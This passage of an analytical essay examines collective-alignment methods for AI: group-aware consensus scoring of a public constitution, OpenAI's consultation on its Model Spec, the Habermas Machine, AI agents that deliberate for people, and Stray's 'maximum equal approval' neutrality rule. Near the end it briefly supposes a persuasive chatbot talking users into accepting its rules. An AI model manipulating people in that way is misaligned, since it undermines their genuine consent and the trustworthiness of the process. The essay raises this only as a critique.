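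The software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

group-aware consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose that 86 per cent of all participants support each of two statements. The first has the support of 86 per cent of the larger group and 85 per cent of the smaller, so it scores 0.73. The second has the support of 99 and 62 per cent, so it scores 0.61. The cut-off was 0.723, which only the first would reach. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", but this is only partly right. The score protects a minority that votes alike and is large enough for the software to pick out as a group. A scattered minority gets no such protection. (The cut-off itself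 had nothing to do with fairness. Huang and colleagues chose it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.)

Researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. Human raters noticed little difference between the two models.

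The public's model was also slightly worse at reproducing the political opinions of Americans across the spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This supports the view that the rules people want a model to follow are a different training target from their own preferences. People with strong political opinions may still want a chatbot to be impartial, and a developer who trained the model to copy their opinions would have missed that. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

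OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation that began with an existing rulebook, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose best answer was debatable, and ranked four responses to each. The reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

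The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, which OpenAI thinks probably influenced how the model read the rules. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Model Spec, and a run without it would have tested this.

The public's role was also only advisory, since OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions. OpenAI had a reason to keep some control, because participants considered each prompt separately, while its reviewers also considered whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. Nobody can see that risk from a single prompt and its responses. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists legitimacy among its own concerns.

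### Group statements and AI representatives

In both consultations, people mostly worked alone when judging statements or responses. Deliberation also lets them respond to one another's reasons. The Habermas Machine, introduced in 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is an AI mediator for this kind of exchange. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses those rankings to select one. The members then critique it, and the system writes a revised version. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time.

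People still have to take part in each of these discussions themselves. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. In the paper's November study, 746 Americans each went through three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In direct discussion, the participant debated four AI agents playing invented people. In the second process, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate. In the baseline, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy without debate.

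| Measure | Gain over baseline, agents | Gain over baseline, direct discussion | Share recovered by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire afterwards | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

(Gains are in standard deviations. The 82 per cent is the published figure, which differs slightly from the ratio of the rounded gains.)

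Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the baseline and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The 68 per cent figure comes from the most favourable of three measures of satisfaction. The direct participation was also a weak form, because all the other speakers in the discussion were AI agents. Participants split evenly when asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans.

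Satisfaction doesn't show that a policy reflected people's views well. Most participants said their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt it had been "steamrolled". In 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents had more influence over the final budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Nobody deserves a larger say because their agent spoke last or ran on a better model. A developer could remove several of these advantages by using one model for everybody, limiting message length and rotating the speaking order.

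### Maximum equal approval

A chatbot has to respond to contested political questions even if people will never agree on the answers. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rule called "maximum equal approval". The same percentage of people on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Suppose a user asks whether the government should abolish private schools, and a developer surveys both sides about three possible answers.

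| Answer | Supporters of abolition who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the case for abolition | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| The best arguments on each side | 70% | 68% | 68% |
| A polite refusal to comment | 55% | 55% | 55% |

If the percentages had to be exactly equal, the refusal would win. But Stray also describes the rule as choosing the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which selects the second answer. This is the better reading, because both sides rate the second answer above the refusal, and a survey of a few hundred people can't reliably detect a gap of two points.

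The rule works because people judge whether an answer is fair to them, not whether they agree with it, so both sides can approve of the same text even though they want opposite policies. The rule also allows the chatbot to change people's minds. Stray argues that a chatbot trained to have no effect on people's opinions would have to hide good arguments or even lie.

Somebody still has to decide what the sides are. If the developer adds a small group that rejects every answer, the lowest approval is close to zero for all three answers and the rule can't choose between them. People who think the moon landing was faked could demand fair treatment as a side. Stray accepts that the results won't always be ideal, and recommends the rule as a default when nothing more specific is known. Neither the rule nor showing several answers side by side helps much when the chatbot has to choose a single action.

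### Who sets up the procedure

Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself the product of combining people's preferences, so the problem returns "one level up". For instance, if people rank several possible constitutions, Arrow's theorem applies to those rankings. The Habermas Machine contains both a model of each person's preferences and a voting rule.

The organisers also affect the result before anyone votes. Huang and colleagues excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI and wrote 21 statements to start the discussion. They removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because their chatbot could not do so. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that when moral disagreement is reasonable, crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to provide enough justification or political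 legitimacy for controversial outputs.

Tan and colleagues reply that people can agree on norms much more easily than on a scale for ranking every possible outcome. They add that no agreement is necessary if a system hardly affects anyone but its user, and each person can have a different system. Where people need an agreement but can't reach one, a developer could use the norms they would hypothetically agree to. That last suggestion brings back the original difficulty, because predicting an agreement requires a model of what each party wants and would settle for.

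The objection is also too strong if it implies that no procedure can be legitimate until an earlier one has approved it, because parliaments and courts would fail that test too. People can accept a procedure because it is public, open to challenge and likely to produce outcomes they favour on other occasions.

The complaint that the developer holds most of the power is harder to answer. In any negotiation, the terms depend on what happens if the talks fail. If the heating stays at 18 degrees when the couple can't agree about the thermostat, the partner who wants 18 has no reason to compromise. Tan and colleagues say it may be enough for everyone to gain relative to a fair starting position. The public doesn't have a fair starting position when a company can ignore the result of its own consultation. Governments could change that by giving the public a binding vote or a right of appeal, which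 is a political remedy rather than a technical one.

### Discretion and shallow agreement

Even if everyone accepts the principles, someone has to apply them. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is tired and can't concentrate. Accuracy may favour listing the possible causes, including serious ones, while reducing her anxiety favours leaving the serious ones out. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls the freedom to decide such cases "alignment discretion".

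One study used the 21 opening statements from Collective Constitutional AI as principles and had GPT-4o judge which response each one favoured in pairs from two public datasets of human comparisons. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either. Where the principles favoured the same response, human annotators still chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in the second.

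Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The annotators weren't working from this list and may have cared about something it left out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When GPT-4o acted as the annotator, it went against the agreed verdict in less than 1 per cent of cases, but it was largely agreeing with its own judgements. The finding that principles conflict is more secure, and rewriting the list won't easily remove the conflict. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles is likely to create more conflicts, while making them more specific may leave more cases uncovered.

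Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) adds that many of a model's interpretations appear only in its responses to users, so an audit based on other texts can miss them.

Agreement on principles may also be shallow. Anthis and colleagues first had AI agents write rules for swarms, large groups of AI agents that work together. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The agents kept disagreeing only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget among competing priorities. They represented invented people, so real people might not have agreed so quickly. But the same thing can happen in any group, because it's easy to agree that a chatbot should be both honest and kind until a case arises in which it can't be both. More people can accept a vague principle, but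 it leaves more decisions to whoever applies it.

A procedure can counter this by making people face the trade-offs, for example by having them divide budgets, rank principles or judge difficult cases, as OpenAI's participants did. Courts control discretion with published reasons, precedents and appeals. Buyl and colleagues want developers to record how annotators and models prioritise principles, so that others can check. Some broad agreements are also specific enough to use without changes. For example, the public's rule that a chatbot should never sexually harass users rarely conflicts with anything else people want from a chatbot.

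### Acceptance as a different goal

These procedures replace the problem of giving everyone what they want with the problem of finding rules they can accept. If people want incompatible things, no consultation will produce a chatbot that does what each of them wants. To find acceptable rules, a developer doesn't need complete rankings from people or a common scale for their satisfaction. The developer also hasn't failed if some people, like the driver, would have preferred another rule.

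In return, the developer has to find out what people accept, and acceptance can be misleading in the same way as approval. A persuasive chatbot could talk its users into accepting its rules, just as a flattering one can earn high ratings. Gabriel's requirement that people endorse the principles on reflection is meant to rule this out, but it raises the same question as Ruth's case about which arguments people should hear and when they have heard enough.

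The new problem is still easier in one respect, because people who want different things can accept the same rule. These studies leave open how often people will do so when the stakes are high, because the participants had little to lose. A more informative study would find people whose work has suffered because of a rule they voted against, and ask them a year later whether they still think the rule is fair.
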